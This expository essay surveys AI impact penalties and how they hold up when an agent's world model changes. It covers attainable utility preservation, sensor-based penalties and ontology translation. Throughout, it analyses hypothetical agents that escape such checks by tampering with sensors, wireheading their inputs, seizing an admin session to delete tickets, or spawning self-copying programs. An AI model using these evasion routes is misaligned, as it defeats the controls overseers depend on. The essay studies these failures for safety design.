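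Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, shared Yudkowsky's pessimism about the proposal but not his reason for it. He pointed out that the agent can always do nothing. If u lies between 0 and 1, no plan can gain enough utility to justify a penalty of more than 1. The designers therefore need a measure that gives mass nanotechnology a penalty of at least 1 and gives some useful plan a penalty smaller than the utility it gains. He also argued that butterfly effects mostly don't add to the penalty, because it depends on the agent's beliefs. The sneeze may well cause or prevent a hurricane, but if the agent can't predict which, it assigns a hurricane the same probability with or without the sneeze.

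Christiano suggested thinking of a hurricane as the XOR of a million events, at least one of them random. The XOR of several yes-or-no events is "yes" when an odd number of them happen. Suppose three coins each land heads with probability 0.9, a sneeze counts as one more head, and a hurricane forms if the total number of heads is odd. Without the sneeze, the probability of a hurricane is 0.729 (three heads) plus 0.027 (exactly one), or 0.756. With the sneeze, it is 0.244. The sneeze changes the probability by 0.512, which is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8. In general, each coin multiplies the change by |2p − 1|, where p is its probability of heads, so a single fair coin reduces the change to zero.

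| Number of coins | Shift if the agent is 90% sure of each coin | Shift if the agent is 99.9% sure of each coin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.980 |
| 50 | 0.000014 | 0.905 |

The coin example also shows to what extent both men could be right. Adding a head always switches the total between odd and even, so the sneeze always changes whether the hurricane forms. An agent that estimated the size of the change directly would get 1 every time. But Armstrong specifies in his post that the agent should estimate the two probabilities first and then subtract, which makes the shift for fifty uncertain coins practically zero. Christiano thought that real weather depends on astronomical numbers of independent quantum events, which would make the shift far smaller.

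The last column matters more for ontology shifts. The agent, the sneeze and the variable ("a hurricane forms") are the same, but the agent's model is now good enough to predict nearly every coin. With fifty coins, the penalty for sneezing rises from almost nothing to about 0.9. The penalty changes even though the variable is fixed, because the agent still calculates the probabilities with its current model. Armstrong and Levinstein have a related worry about an agent that modifies its own probability module. They write that if the penalty is carelessly defined, even a change in how the agent pre-processes the module's inputs might change what R means.

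Predictions can only improve so far. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), no intelligence could forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead, because tiny uncertainties grow too quickly. So even an agent with an excellent understanding of physics should be unable to trace a sneeze to a hurricane next month, though it may be able to trace many other effects.

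A third commenter gave the example of an AI that has to say whether a program halts, where the program's design means that a "yes" proves a theorem. The AI works out that the theorem will lead to a new insight in applied physics, then to a new way of producing energy, then to one of a few very different futures. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would reveal that the question is important. So the AI, which must minimise its influence, does something drastic. Yudkowsky said he would have picked a similar example, in which the answer predictably leads a researcher to break up with their partner and the AI goes to extreme lengths to reunite them. A single predictable effect is enough for his argument, and Christiano's coins don't help, since the agent knows how they will land.

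Christiano replied that his own version excluded both cases. It would penalise only changes outside a well-insulated box during the next hour. After thirty minutes the operators would destroy everything in the box except one stored answer, which they would read only after the hour was over. The theorem and the break-up would then fall outside the period the penalty covers. Yudkowsky asked whether the design's safety came from the impact measure at all, or from the short time horizon, the small output and the destruction of the computer. Christiano more or less accepted the point. He called the scheme "just a formalization" of staying in the box, and said the stored answer could still be malicious.

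Christiano's argument about unpredictable effects seems to me correct for a penalty that subtracts one probability from another, but wrong for one that measures physical differences.

 

He acknowledged a drawback that matters more here. His scheme still requires "reaching into the ontology" to specify the coarse-graining, the event X and the length of time. He doubted that anyone could define "the inside of the box" or the next hour for an AI. Designers would have to find these things in the agent's model and then make sure they could still find them after every revision.

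To deal with predictable effects, Armstrong instead wanted the penalty to be the largest deviation in any variable at any moment, so that an agent couldn't seize control and escape the penalty by tidying up afterwards. An agent that could foresee a large effect of its answer would then output nothing. To get any work out of it, designers would need variables that small actions change unpredictably and large actions change predictably, which he admitted was "a tall order". The better the agent's model, the fewer such variables there are. Yudkowsky also doubted that doing nothing was safe, because the agent could still use the timing of its display or the radiation from its circuits to serve its other goals.

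Arbital lists another danger, "chaotic permissiveness", in which an agent reasons that any action will rearrange the whole atmosphere anyway, so it may as well arrange the air to suit its goals. A penalty on beliefs handles this fairly well, because steering a storm makes a particular outcome more probable, while a butterfly flapping its wings doesn't. The penalty could therefore distinguish Krakovna's butterfly from her hurricane-steering agent without referring to human values, provided that the storm's path affects a variable on the list.

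### Sensor readings and commands

An agent can replace atoms with quarks in its world model and still receive signals from the same camera and send commands to the same motors. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman treats these signals as fixed. One function extracts the sensor readings from the real state of the environment, and a second, which the designers write, extracts the corresponding readings from a state of the model. For every starting state and every action, the two sets of readings must approximately match, immediately and one step later. The reward function depends on the model's states only through the second function, so the rest of the model can be almost a black box.

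The commands have to keep their meaning too. Holtman describes a model that reproduces every past observation perfectly but ignores the command the agent wants to evaluate. It might be a giant lookup table, or take its commands from a simulation of the agent's own hardware. Such a model predicts the same future for every plan, so any penalty on predicted readings would also be the same for every plan, even though all the sensor variables are still in place. Holtman's criterion rules out such models because it covers every combination of state and action, including those the agent has never tried. He expects that a preference for compact models, plus some random exploration, will usually be enough to satisfy the criterion.

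Holtman also shows what a penalty on sensor readings could look like. A paperclip-making agent gets its reward from a sensor that counts paperclips. Burglar-alarm sensors surround the counter and the agent's computer, and send a breach signal of 1 if anything enters and 0 otherwise. The reward at each step is

min(M, paperclip count) − β · B · breach

where M is a cap, say 5,000, and B is the most that the agent could ever earn under that cap. Suppose the agent finds a way to tamper with the counter that has a 99% chance of escaping the alarm. With β = 200, the remaining 1% costs it 0.01 × 200B, or 2B on average, and tampering can't earn more than B. The agent leaves the counter alone.

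None of this refers to paperclips, atoms or intruders, so a change in the agent's understanding of physics needn't affect it. But as Holtman points out, the agent now maximises a number in an input register, which it can do by making more paperclips, altering the counter, or altering the computer so that high numbers appear in the register directly. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* objects more generally to goals about the agent's own inputs. De Blanc grants that such goals avoid ontological crises, since the set of possible inputs doesn't change, but he finds them unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world and any signal is only a proxy for it. The inputs also stay fixed only as long as the hardware does. De Blanc's own method assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he leaves their replacement as an open problem.

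Armstrong's coarse facts have the same problem. He conceded that an AI might take over the cosmos while barely changing the reported GDP figures, and a commenter explained why this is hard to avoid. Designers can refer to the concentration of iron itself or to a sensor that reports it, but the agent could tamper with the sensor. If the designers could make the agent care about the iron itself, the commenter said, they would already have solved much of the problem of pointing it at human preferences.

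Using sensors for both terms also lets them fail together in a new way. The paperclip count and the breach signal both arrive in registers in the same computer, so one alteration there could raise the count and hold the breach signal at 0. Holtman's remedy for undiscovered tricks like this is a honeypot, a button with its own alarm and a reward larger than B. The penalty for setting off this alarm is larger than the button's reward but smaller than the penalties elsewhere. An agent that finds an easy way to fool the sensors should press the button first, which triggers a shutdown. This works only if the agent has limited resources and the shutdown mechanism gives it no reason to disable the mechanism beforehand.

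### Keeping the original concepts for scoring

A forum commenter wondered whether designers could permanently anchor an agent to its original ontology. The agent could build whatever models it needed, but it would have to assign value using the concepts it started with. The commenter thought people do something similar, and that our confusions about moral philosophy look rather like an ontological crisis.

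In the storeroom, the agent would plan in terms of "fine powder" but keep "flour" and "dust" for scoring. It could keep the entire old model and run each plan through it as well. The old model would still predict that hosing out the room washes away the flour, so the penalty would still be 20. Alternatively, the agent could predict with the new model and convert the results into the old concepts, but someone would have to supply a translation between the two models.

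Running the old model avoids the translation but also gives up what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent discovers that a certain sound frequency makes powder clump together, and plans to collect the dust that way. The old model has no link between sound and powder, so it predicts that the flour will stay as it was, and the penalty for ruining every sack is zero. The plan may not make sense in the old model at all if it consists of steps that only the new concepts can describe.

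### Harm through channels that the variables leave out

The coarse-fact penalty does better here because it combines old variables with up-to-date predictions. Suppose that in 1930 designers wrote a list of coarse facts for an agent that makes refrigerators, and included air pressure, food prices and death rates but not ozone. Decades later, the agent learns that its refrigerant, a chlorofluorocarbon, destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere. The loss of ozone adds nothing to the penalty by itself. But if the agent also predicts that more ultraviolet light will cause more deaths from skin cancer, the penalty goes up because the death rate is on the list.

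This protection works only if the harm reaches a listed variable within the period the penalty covers. With Christiano's one-hour limit, the refrigerant would add nothing to the agent's penalty. Sensor-based penalties have a similar gap, since alarms around a computer don't detect changes in the stratosphere. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan will tend to favour plans that exploit such gaps, as it would any other loophole in a penalty.

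Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised a version of this problem in a comment under Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017). Armstrong and Levinstein had imagined two low-impact AIs that each work out one coordinate for aiming a laser at an approaching asteroid. Kosoy argued that if people already have a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, they can use a safe system that only does mathematics. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, even a "correct" coordinate could be dangerous, because it might influence the world in a way that nobody intended.

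Armstrong proposes filling gaps in the list by adding more variables, and he thought people could easily come up with thousands. This should help against harms that spread widely. It helps much less against a harm that doesn't change any listed variable, and a commenter objected that not knowing where to look for a loophole doesn't count in a design's favour. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to any values it chose, so the penalty has to deter the AI before it starts to take control.

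Holtman suggests combining fixed sensors with a check on the model's contents. If engineers can read the model as a list of physical objects, they can add a function that searches it for anything new inside the safety zone. That function would fail if the agent stopped representing the world as objects, while the alarm sensors would keep working. Until then, it could detect an intruder that the alarm had missed. But the two checks are not fully independent, because the learning system builds its list of objects from sensor data, and misleading data could put an object in the wrong place.

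## The view that the penalty should measure what the agent can achieve

A list of fixed variables protects only what its designers thought to include. Alex Turner, then a researcher at Oregon State University, wanted a penalty that needs no such list. In 2018 he listed requirements for impact measures, including that they be "ontology-invariant", meaning that an agent should calculate roughly the same impact for the same actions and results, however it describes its surroundings. A measure that counts changes in the identity of objects fails this test, because an agent with different concepts would count different objects.

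Turner has since withdrawn the list as a way of grading impact measures. In a series of posts that he began in 2019, he argued that an event matters to someone when it changes how well they can get what they want, which he calls their attainable utility, and that impact isn't primarily about the state of the world. If he is right, designers could penalise changes in attainable utility without specifying which things in the world matter, and the penalty might still work after the agent's concepts change.

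### Bonuses, quarks and unreachable stars

Turner asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus in two situations. In the first, they have no idea what anything is made of but can still go about their day. In the second, they have their usual knowledge of physics. He predicts that the bonus will feel like an equally big deal both times. If people judged impact by comparing descriptions of the world that depended on their ontology, confusion about what the world is made of should also confuse their sense of impact. Learning about quarks doesn't usually affect anyone's ability to get what they want.

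Turner argues against the view that people judge impact by comparing world states in a fixed set of everyday concepts. His example is a person who reads a physics textbook, concludes that love can't exist because there are only particles, and for a while doesn't know what matters. If the concepts behind our sense of impact were fixed, this crisis shouldn't disturb it. Turner remembers going through such a crisis himself and being unsure what was a big deal until it ended. He thinks the person has failed to connect the new picture of the world to the things they value, so they don't know whether there is any utility left to attain.

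He also imagines someone jumbling up stars that nobody will ever be able to reach. This would change the state of the world enormously, but it wouldn't matter to us.

The evidence is thin, consisting of a prediction about how a bonus would feel and one person's memory, and it concerns people rather than AI agents. The crisis example also offers little reassurance that the penalty would work as a backstop if the objective failed. In Turner's account, people lose their sense of impact because they have lost track of what they value. An agent that measured impact by its ability to achieve its task objective would have the same weakness, since an ontology shift that broke the objective would also break the measure. Turner has described the aim as measuring how well the agent can achieve its own formally specified goal, but the version he and his colleagues tested uses separate auxiliary rewards,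 so the penalty could still work after the objective breaks.

Turner's case for penalising the agent's abilities rests on what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture: most goals that differ from ours lead to catastrophe because an agent can pursue almost any goal better with more power. If so, an agent that doesn't gain power should be fairly safe, even if it knows nothing about what people want. A paperclip agent of this kind would make its production a little more efficient instead of building factories everywhere. Turner's answer to whether the agent's ontology is reasonable is "Who cares", since the agent is looking at its own abilities and not at its physical effects. He is talking about the concept of such a penalty, though, and says there is still a gap between the concept and any formula.

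### Attainable utility preservation

The formula that he and his colleagues used is called attainable utility preservation. In the version given by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here s is the current state, a is the action being considered and ∅ is doing nothing. R is the reward the designers specified for the task. The designers also supply N auxiliary rewards, R_1 to R_N, which the sum runs over. Q_i(s, a) is the total future reward, counted by R_i, that the agent could collect if it took action a now and then did its best to maximise R_i, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The strength λ works as in the other penalties. The penalty compares how well the agent *could* do on each R_i after taking action a with how well it could do after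 doing nothing.

Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change in ability, it penalizes a gain as much as an equal loss. It penalizes an agent for destroying its own tools and also for taking over a power station.

Turner and colleagues also prove that the penalty is small for actions that are easy to undo. Suppose that auxiliary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each step's delay reduces the value of a reward by 3%. The total value is then at most about 33. If the agent can reliably get from one state to another and back within three steps each way, the values of the two states can't differ by more than about 2.9, whatever the auxiliary reward. The penalty for moving a crate is therefore small when the agent can move it back. But this guarantee assumes that the agent returns to exactly the same state, which it never does in a model that tracks molecules. The penalty may still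 be small if the auxiliary rewards ignore the molecules.

### A new concept with old values

The formula has no terms for vases or atoms, but someone has to estimate its Q values, and the estimates depend on what the agent knows. A hypothetical example shows how wrong these estimates can be.

An agent answers support tickets for a company, and its task objective rewards every ticket that disappears from the list. It also has two auxiliary rewards, one for blue pixels in its camera image and one for loud sound at its microphone. A technician has left open an administrator session that will lock unless someone uses it immediately. At first, the agent's model represents the session as a window full of meaningless text. After the agent acquires the concept of administrator access, it predicts that it could use the session to control every screen and loudspeaker in the building and to delete all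 the tickets.

Suppose that λ is 1, that answering tickets earns 6 and leaves both auxiliary values unchanged, and that taking over the session and deleting the tickets earns 14. The agent can attain 5 on each auxiliary reward if it does nothing and 15 on each if it takes over the session. The penalty for the takeover is therefore (10 + 10)/2, or 10, which reduces its score to 4. Answering tickets still scores 6, so the agent keeps doing that.

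| Source of the value estimates | Values if it does nothing | Values if it takes over | Penalty | Score for taking over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, session about to lock | 5 and 5 | 15 and 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Old model | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 0 | 14 |
| New model, session stays open | 14.5 and 14.5 | 15 and 15 | 0.5 | 13.5 |

The second row describes an agent that plans with its new model but still takes its value estimates from the old one. In the old model the session is just text, so using it changes nothing, and the penalty is 0. The agent takes over the session and deletes the tickets, using a single new concept to exploit its objective while the penalty still relies on the old model.

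Keeping the estimates up to date doesn't always solve this, as the last row shows. Q_i(s, ∅) is the value of doing nothing for *one step* and then doing whatever is best for R_i. If the session stays open, the agent could take it over a moment later, so doing nothing now is worth almost as much as acting. The new concept has raised both values by about the same amount, so the increase cancels out in the subtraction. The agent is therefore penalized for taking an opportunity that would otherwise disappear, but not for learning that a lasting opportunity exists, and only slightly for using it.

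Turner responds to worries about ontology by arguing that, in realistic settings, the auxiliary rewards are functions of the agent's sensory input, which stays the same when the agent's concepts change. The definition of each reward therefore stays the same too, but the estimate of how much of it the agent could get can still change.

Sensory rewards also have a ceiling. Suppose the agent learns that its camera images arrive in a part of its memory that it can write to. It can then make every image entirely blue and alter the sound in a similar way. Both auxiliary values reach their maximum whether or not the agent takes over the session, so the penalty is 0, except for power that would keep the agent running longer. Turner regards the ability to "wirehead", or to score highly by controlling one's own input, as a direct measure of an agent's power. That seems reasonable while this control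 is hard to get, but once the agent has it, further power hardly changes the measure. If the task reward is also a sensor reading, the reward and the penalty then fail together, as they could with Holtman's paperclip counter and alarm.

### The SafeLife experiment

Turner first tested attainable utility preservation in tiny gridworlds with a few dozen states. SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, was a harder test environment. The cells of its grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and small changes can have large, chaotic consequences. Wainwright and Eckersley, who introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), thought that attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments like theirs.

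Turner and colleagues tried it a year later. Their agent walks around the grid and creates or destroys cells next to itself. It earns its task reward either for keeping grey cells alive in marked areas or for removing red ones, and green cells don't affect that reward. To score side effects, they compared where the green cells were at the end of the game with where they would have been without the agent. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one green pattern typically adds about 4.

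With billions of possible states, assigning a random reward to each and learning its value was infeasible. Turner and colleagues instead had the agent take 100,000 random steps and used the images it collected to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each image and reconstruct it. This one compressed each image into a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward. Nobody had chosen what the number represented. Over the next million steps, a second network learned the Q values for this reward. Turner and colleagues then froze that network and trained the agent with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, gradually raising λ from 0.001 to 0.1.

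The table compares the result with an agent that they trained using the same learning algorithm, PPO, and no penalty.

| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells, easy version | Higher | 28% |
| Build grey cells, more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Build grey cells, with random yellow cells appearing | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

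Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty sometimes raised the task reward because it happened to guide the agent's learning. They also tried a cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting values. The agent with the cruder penalty caused fewer side effects than the agent with their own penalty in two of the three tasks without yellow cells, but it earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing.

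These results give some support to Turner's view that the content of the auxiliary rewards matters less than one would expect, since one arbitrary number was enough to protect patterns it wasn't meant to describe. But the representation still mattered. When the auxiliary reward was a random combination of pixels instead of the autoencoder's number, the penalty halved the side effects in the task with yellow cells and did little elsewhere. When the agent met a new environment in every game, the version with a single number earned less task reward. Turner and colleagues speculate that one number couldn't encode so many environments, which would have made the penalty less meaningful. They couldn't explain why using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked badly, although using more had helped in the gridworlds.

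The experiment involved no ontology shift. The agent learned by trial and error, without a world model like the diamond maximiser's, and Turner and colleagues scored it on the same environments it had trained in. The frozen value network put the agent in the same position as the support agent with old values. This was harmless because SafeLife's rules never change and the agent had no new kinds of power to discover. Freezing the network has the same trade-off as keeping an old model for scoring plans.

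Later work has mostly varied the formula. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), a gridworld agent with 20 random auxiliary rewards behaved the same way when researchers removed the absolute value, so that gains in ability raised the penalty and losses lowered it. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) again compares Q values with those for doing nothing at each step, but penalizes only harmful changes. The penalty in *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) again uses named variables and adds up the changes in those the agent isn't supposed to control. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of Turner's penalty but replaces the Q values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller language models. None of this work seems to test the penalty on an agent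 whose concepts change.

### The bucket of water

The main challenge to Turner's claim about ontology came in a forum thread. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) imagines a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. In its way is a bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool. The fastest route is to run through and kick the bucket into the pool. If people care only about having a bucketful of water, the robot can reverse this by refilling the bucket. If someone has balanced the salts for an industrial process, reversing it takes a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath of somebody's late husband, nothing can reverse it. The bucket, the pool and the robot are the same in all three cases, so Armstrong concludes that no measure can distinguish the cases without some information about human preferences.

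Turner replied in the comments that this was the wrong way to look at the problem. His agent would simply walk around the bucket, because kicking it would change the attainable utility of most auxiliary rewards, and leaving it alone carried no risk. He argued that designers don't need to think about molecules or ontologies, and that what matters is that the agent doesn't take power away from people. Armstrong objected that leaving the bucket alone can't be a general policy, because almost any action does irreparable harm according to some utility function, so an agent that avoided all such harm would do nothing.

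Victoria Krakovna ("Vika" on the forum) thought that the discussion of molecules was a distraction. In her view, attainable utility gives the same answer only across representations that are consistent with the true human reward, meaning those that never give two situations the same description if people value them differently. She had pointed out in an earlier exchange that some restriction like this is unavoidable, because without it the measure would also have to agree with a representation that puts every possible situation into one category, where every action has an impact of 0. But a measure that uses no information about human values can't check whether its representation is consistent with the true reward, so it may give the same penalty for kicking a precious bucket and a worthless one.

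Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner called it very cogent but said there was a deeper disagreement about what an impact measure needs to do. Turner had stated part of Krakovna's condition himself in a note to his 2019 series, where he says that an ontology can't be "ridiculous", with everything as a single state, but is acceptable as long as it lets you represent what you care about. People's concepts usually meet this condition because people learn to notice what matters to them. There is much less reason to expect suitable concepts from an AI agent that learns them to predict its sensor readings.

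Krakovna's earlier comments use vases to illustrate one concept splitting into two. In a version with invented numbers, an auxiliary reward for having a vase in the room has a value of 10. The agent's model then begins to distinguish green vases from blue ones. If designers keep the original reward, which covers vases of either colour, painting a green vase blue leaves the value at 10 and the penalty at 0. If they draw a new random reward from the finer model, it may cover only green vases. Irreversibly painting the vase blue then reduces the value to 0, so the penalty is 10. Krakovna concluded that the measure is invariant only if designers define it over the coarsest representation consistent with the true reward, and that a suitable version of relative reachability would be invariant under the same condition.

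Merging concepts is more dangerous than splitting them. The storeroom agent that replaced "dust" and "flour" with "fine powder" has left the consistent set, because the bakery values flour and not dust. If the agent swapped the flour for an equal weight of dust, the swap would not affect any auxiliary reward stated in terms of fine powder, however many such rewards the designers supplied. The same merger had already led the agent's objective to reward the loss of flour.

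Sensory rewards offer some protection here. If dust and flour look different to the camera, a reward for particular pixels can still distinguish them, and an agent that has to predict those pixels accurately has a reason to keep the two concepts separate. But sharper senses cause a different problem. Krakovna worried that if the auxiliary rewards are random, nearly all of them will depend on details that nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules. An agent that can't perceive molecules avoids this problem, but it may also be unable to perceive a poisonous gas. Turner replied that different arrangements of air molecules alone wouldn't affect the version of the penalty he proposed for the real world.

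Another commenter in the bucket thread was more hopeful, arguing that for most utility functions, the particular atoms in the bucket don't matter and its contents are useful only as a means to something else. The loss from kicking it over is therefore roughly the cost of mixing the water again. The penalty would be large for an expensive salt mixture and small for a cheap one, without any information about human preferences. This works well for the industrial bucket if the agent estimates costs correctly. It doesn't help the widow, because her bathwater has no use or price.

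Krakovna and Armstrong were closer to agreement by the end of the thread. Krakovna had no objection to building human preferences into the weights on the auxiliary rewards, as long as this took less information about human values than a full account of them would. She suggested that an agent could infer such preferences from the state in which it finds the world. Armstrong agreed, and added that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as low impact. This position is sensible, but it gives up part of what made attainable utility attractive here, because auxiliary rewards that include information about bathwater and widows need concepts for those things.

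### Whether attainable utility still tracks power

Even perfect estimates in a suitable representation would only measure how well the agent can score on its auxiliary rewards. Designers care about this number because it usually rises with the agent's power and changes when the agent causes side effects. Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, who worked with him on model splintering, argue that this connection holds in typical situations but not in general. Where it fails, the formula is still well defined, but preserving attainable utility no longer limits power or reduces side effects.

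For example, the support agent could start a second program that deletes tickets and copies itself to every computer in the company, without helping or hindering the first agent. The first agent could still see about as many blue pixels as before, so the agent gets almost no penalty, even though the two programs together are far more powerful than the agent was alone. An agent might see no point in such a plan until it acquires the concept of a separate program that shares its goals.

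*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related point that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. People benefit only to the extent that their options depend on the same things. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't show up in its auxiliary values. This mattered little in SafeLife, because a destroyed pattern of cells is lost to everyone.

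Naiff and Goel object that attainable utility seems to conflate impact with utility, which are correlated but distinct. They would rather train a separate classifier on people's ratings of the impact of various outcomes. To keep later updates of the world model from disrupting the learned concept of impact, they suggest training the classifier only after the agent has a world model, and in a way that leaves that model unchanged. The classifier would then match the world model as it was when its training ended. An agent that kept learning afterwards would face the same choice as before, between an old measure and one that someone must update.

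### "Choose two"

Turner made a more cautious claim in a forum comment, which he marked as low-confidence. He suspected, without yet giving his reasons, that designers may have to "choose two" of three properties: a large effect on the world, no need for an ontology, and few or no assumptions about human values. He could see how attainable utility preservation might produce small good effects without a specified ontology or information about values. He could also see how an agent might have large positive effects and still avoid catastrophes if designers assumed an ontology but little about human preferences.

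If he is right, a penalty that doesn't depend on the agent's ontology is available only for agents with modest jobs, such as those at the support desk and the slightly more efficient paperclip factory. An agent meant to do something big, such as developing a new source of energy, would need a penalty that relies on an ontology, so its designers would again have to worry about ontology changes.

Turner was commenting on a post whose author doubted the claim about large effects. A safe agent must avoid unacceptable behaviour but may sometimes fail in acceptable ways. For example, a self-driving car crashing is a tragedy, but a car deliberately covering up a crash is unacceptable. The post's author couldn't see how to draw this line consistently without inferring human values. Turner answered that people should be more careful about claiming that something requires information about values,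 since there may be another way to get the same behaviour. Building an AI that does only small things shouldn't require a full account of what people value, even though it seems to require a list of everything the AI mustn't do.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, was sceptical about the modest agents too. He expected a strong trade-off between usefulness and the other two aims of an impact measure, preventing every catastrophe and not relying on human values. A λ high enough to prevent all catastrophes might also prevent most useful plans. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues found settings that kept 98% of the task reward with just over half of the side effects. When they raised the final value of λ from 0.1 to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. A useful setting therefore existed, but the agent cannot seize power over anyone in this game, and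 a setting that protects green cells may not be strict enough to prevent a catastrophe.

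## The view that both can be translated into the new model

Using fixed sensor readings or attainable utility is an attempt to make the penalty independent of the agent's changing concepts. Another approach is to let the concepts change and translate the new model's states back into the old ones. If the agent could work out which old state each new state corresponds to, it could feed the old states into the functions its designers wrote. A chemist makes a similar translation when identifying an atom with six protons in its nucleus as carbon. The task objective and the impact penalty take the same states as input, so one good translation would repair both.

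### De Blanc's procedure

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc gives a procedure for finding such a translation between two simple models. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. At every step the agent issues a command, the model moves to a state, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each command x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The designers defined the utility function U on the states of the old model, which has tables T₀ˣ and A₀. The agent now prefers a new model, which has tables T₁ˣ and A₁ and the same commands and possible sensor readings.

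De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(t | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state t. The utility of a new state is then an average over old ones:

U₁(s) = Σ φ(t | s) · U(t)

If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10, and otherwise to one worth 0, it is worth 7.

De Blanc chooses φ using only the structure of the two models. If the models are identical apart from the names of their states, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, it should come close. He expects some similarity because both models describe the same reality. He also introduces a map ψ from old states to new ones (he writes it φ⁻¹, although it needn't be a true inverse) and tests how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. The agent translates a new state with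 φ, predicts the effect of a command with the old model, and translates the result back with ψ. The result should match the new model's own prediction. The same test applies in the other direction, and translated states should also predict the right sensor readings.

The best pair of maps minimises

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the starting states. It is zero when two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as the approximation gives less probability to what the original predicts. If the new model is certain of an outcome and the translated prediction gives it a probability of only 0.5, D is about 0.69. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the sizes of the tables. The version above follows de Blanc's explanation in words.)

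### A corridor that turns out to be longer

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while every other location has a utility of 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. Most people would say it should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that, at a stretch, it might stop one step short, since the corridor is longer than it thought.

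He used hill-climbing, a search that starts from random values and keeps making small improvements. The search got stuck in several places, so he ran it ten times and took the best result. There, φ maps the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one. It maps new location 2 to old location 2 and new location 4 to old location 3, and splits the middle location almost evenly between old location 2 (probability 0.503) and old location 3 (0.496). The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as it should be.

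De Blanc remarks that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends, but locations 2 and 4 of the new corridor come back as themselves only 72% of the time, and the middle location only 28% of the time. Predictions made through the old model are also less accurate. A step to the right from the middle leads to location 4, but predicting that step through the old model gives location 4 a probability of only 36%, and the right end about 50%, by his figures. The goal survives translation because it depends only on the right end, and both ends have exact counterparts in the old model.

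He calls the method ad hoc and says that it covers only this class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and large models with internal structure. He imagines programmers writing a utility function for one model they understand, then using the procedure to translate it to a family of other models before they turn the agent on. An agent that later came up with a model outside that family would have to translate its own goal while it was running.

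### Applying the map to a penalty

De Blanc applied his map only to utility functions. The derivation here, which extends it to an impact penalty, is not his.

Suppose the corridor agent also has a penalty equal to the number of steps between where it ends up and where it would have been if it had done nothing. It is standing in the middle of the new corridor, so that is the baseline. The obvious way to translate the penalty, averaging over the old states that each location might correspond to as we did for the utility, penalizes the agent for standing still. This happens because the outcome and the baseline are both now uncertain and are averaged over separately, so half the time the agent is mapped to old location 2 and its baseline to old location 3, or the other way round.

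| Where the agent ends up | True number of steps | Average of the old distances | Distance between average old positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Location 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Middle (baseline) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Location 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right end | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the penalty uses the average of the old distances, the agent has no reason to prefer staying where it is to moving one step. The method in the last column fixes this by averaging the positions before comparing them. That works in a corridor, but there is no average of a whole vase and a broken one. So the same φ that translated the goal perfectly can still damage the penalty, depending on how the designers apply it.

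A more serious problem arises when φ sends two new states, a and b, to the same old state. Then

U(φ(a)) = U(φ(b)) and d(φ(a), φ(c)) = d(φ(b), φ(c))

for every baseline c. The difference between a and b affects neither the objective nor the penalty, and no value of λ can change that. For example, an agent might protect an archive from fire, with a penalty on changes to the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of the gas in the room. These are the four variables of the simple gas model, which doesn't distinguish one gas from another. The agent then learns about oxygen and nitrogen and realises that it can prevent fires by filling the archive with pure nitrogen at the same pressure and temperature. All four old variables stay the same, so the translated penalty is zero, and the next archivist to walk in suffocates. The penalty could still prevent this if the old model also contained archivists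 and the new one predicted their deaths. Nothing is wrong with the translation as such, since "gas" is the correct old word for both gases. But the penalty was there to cover harms the designers hadn't thought of, and here it misses one because they had no concept for it.

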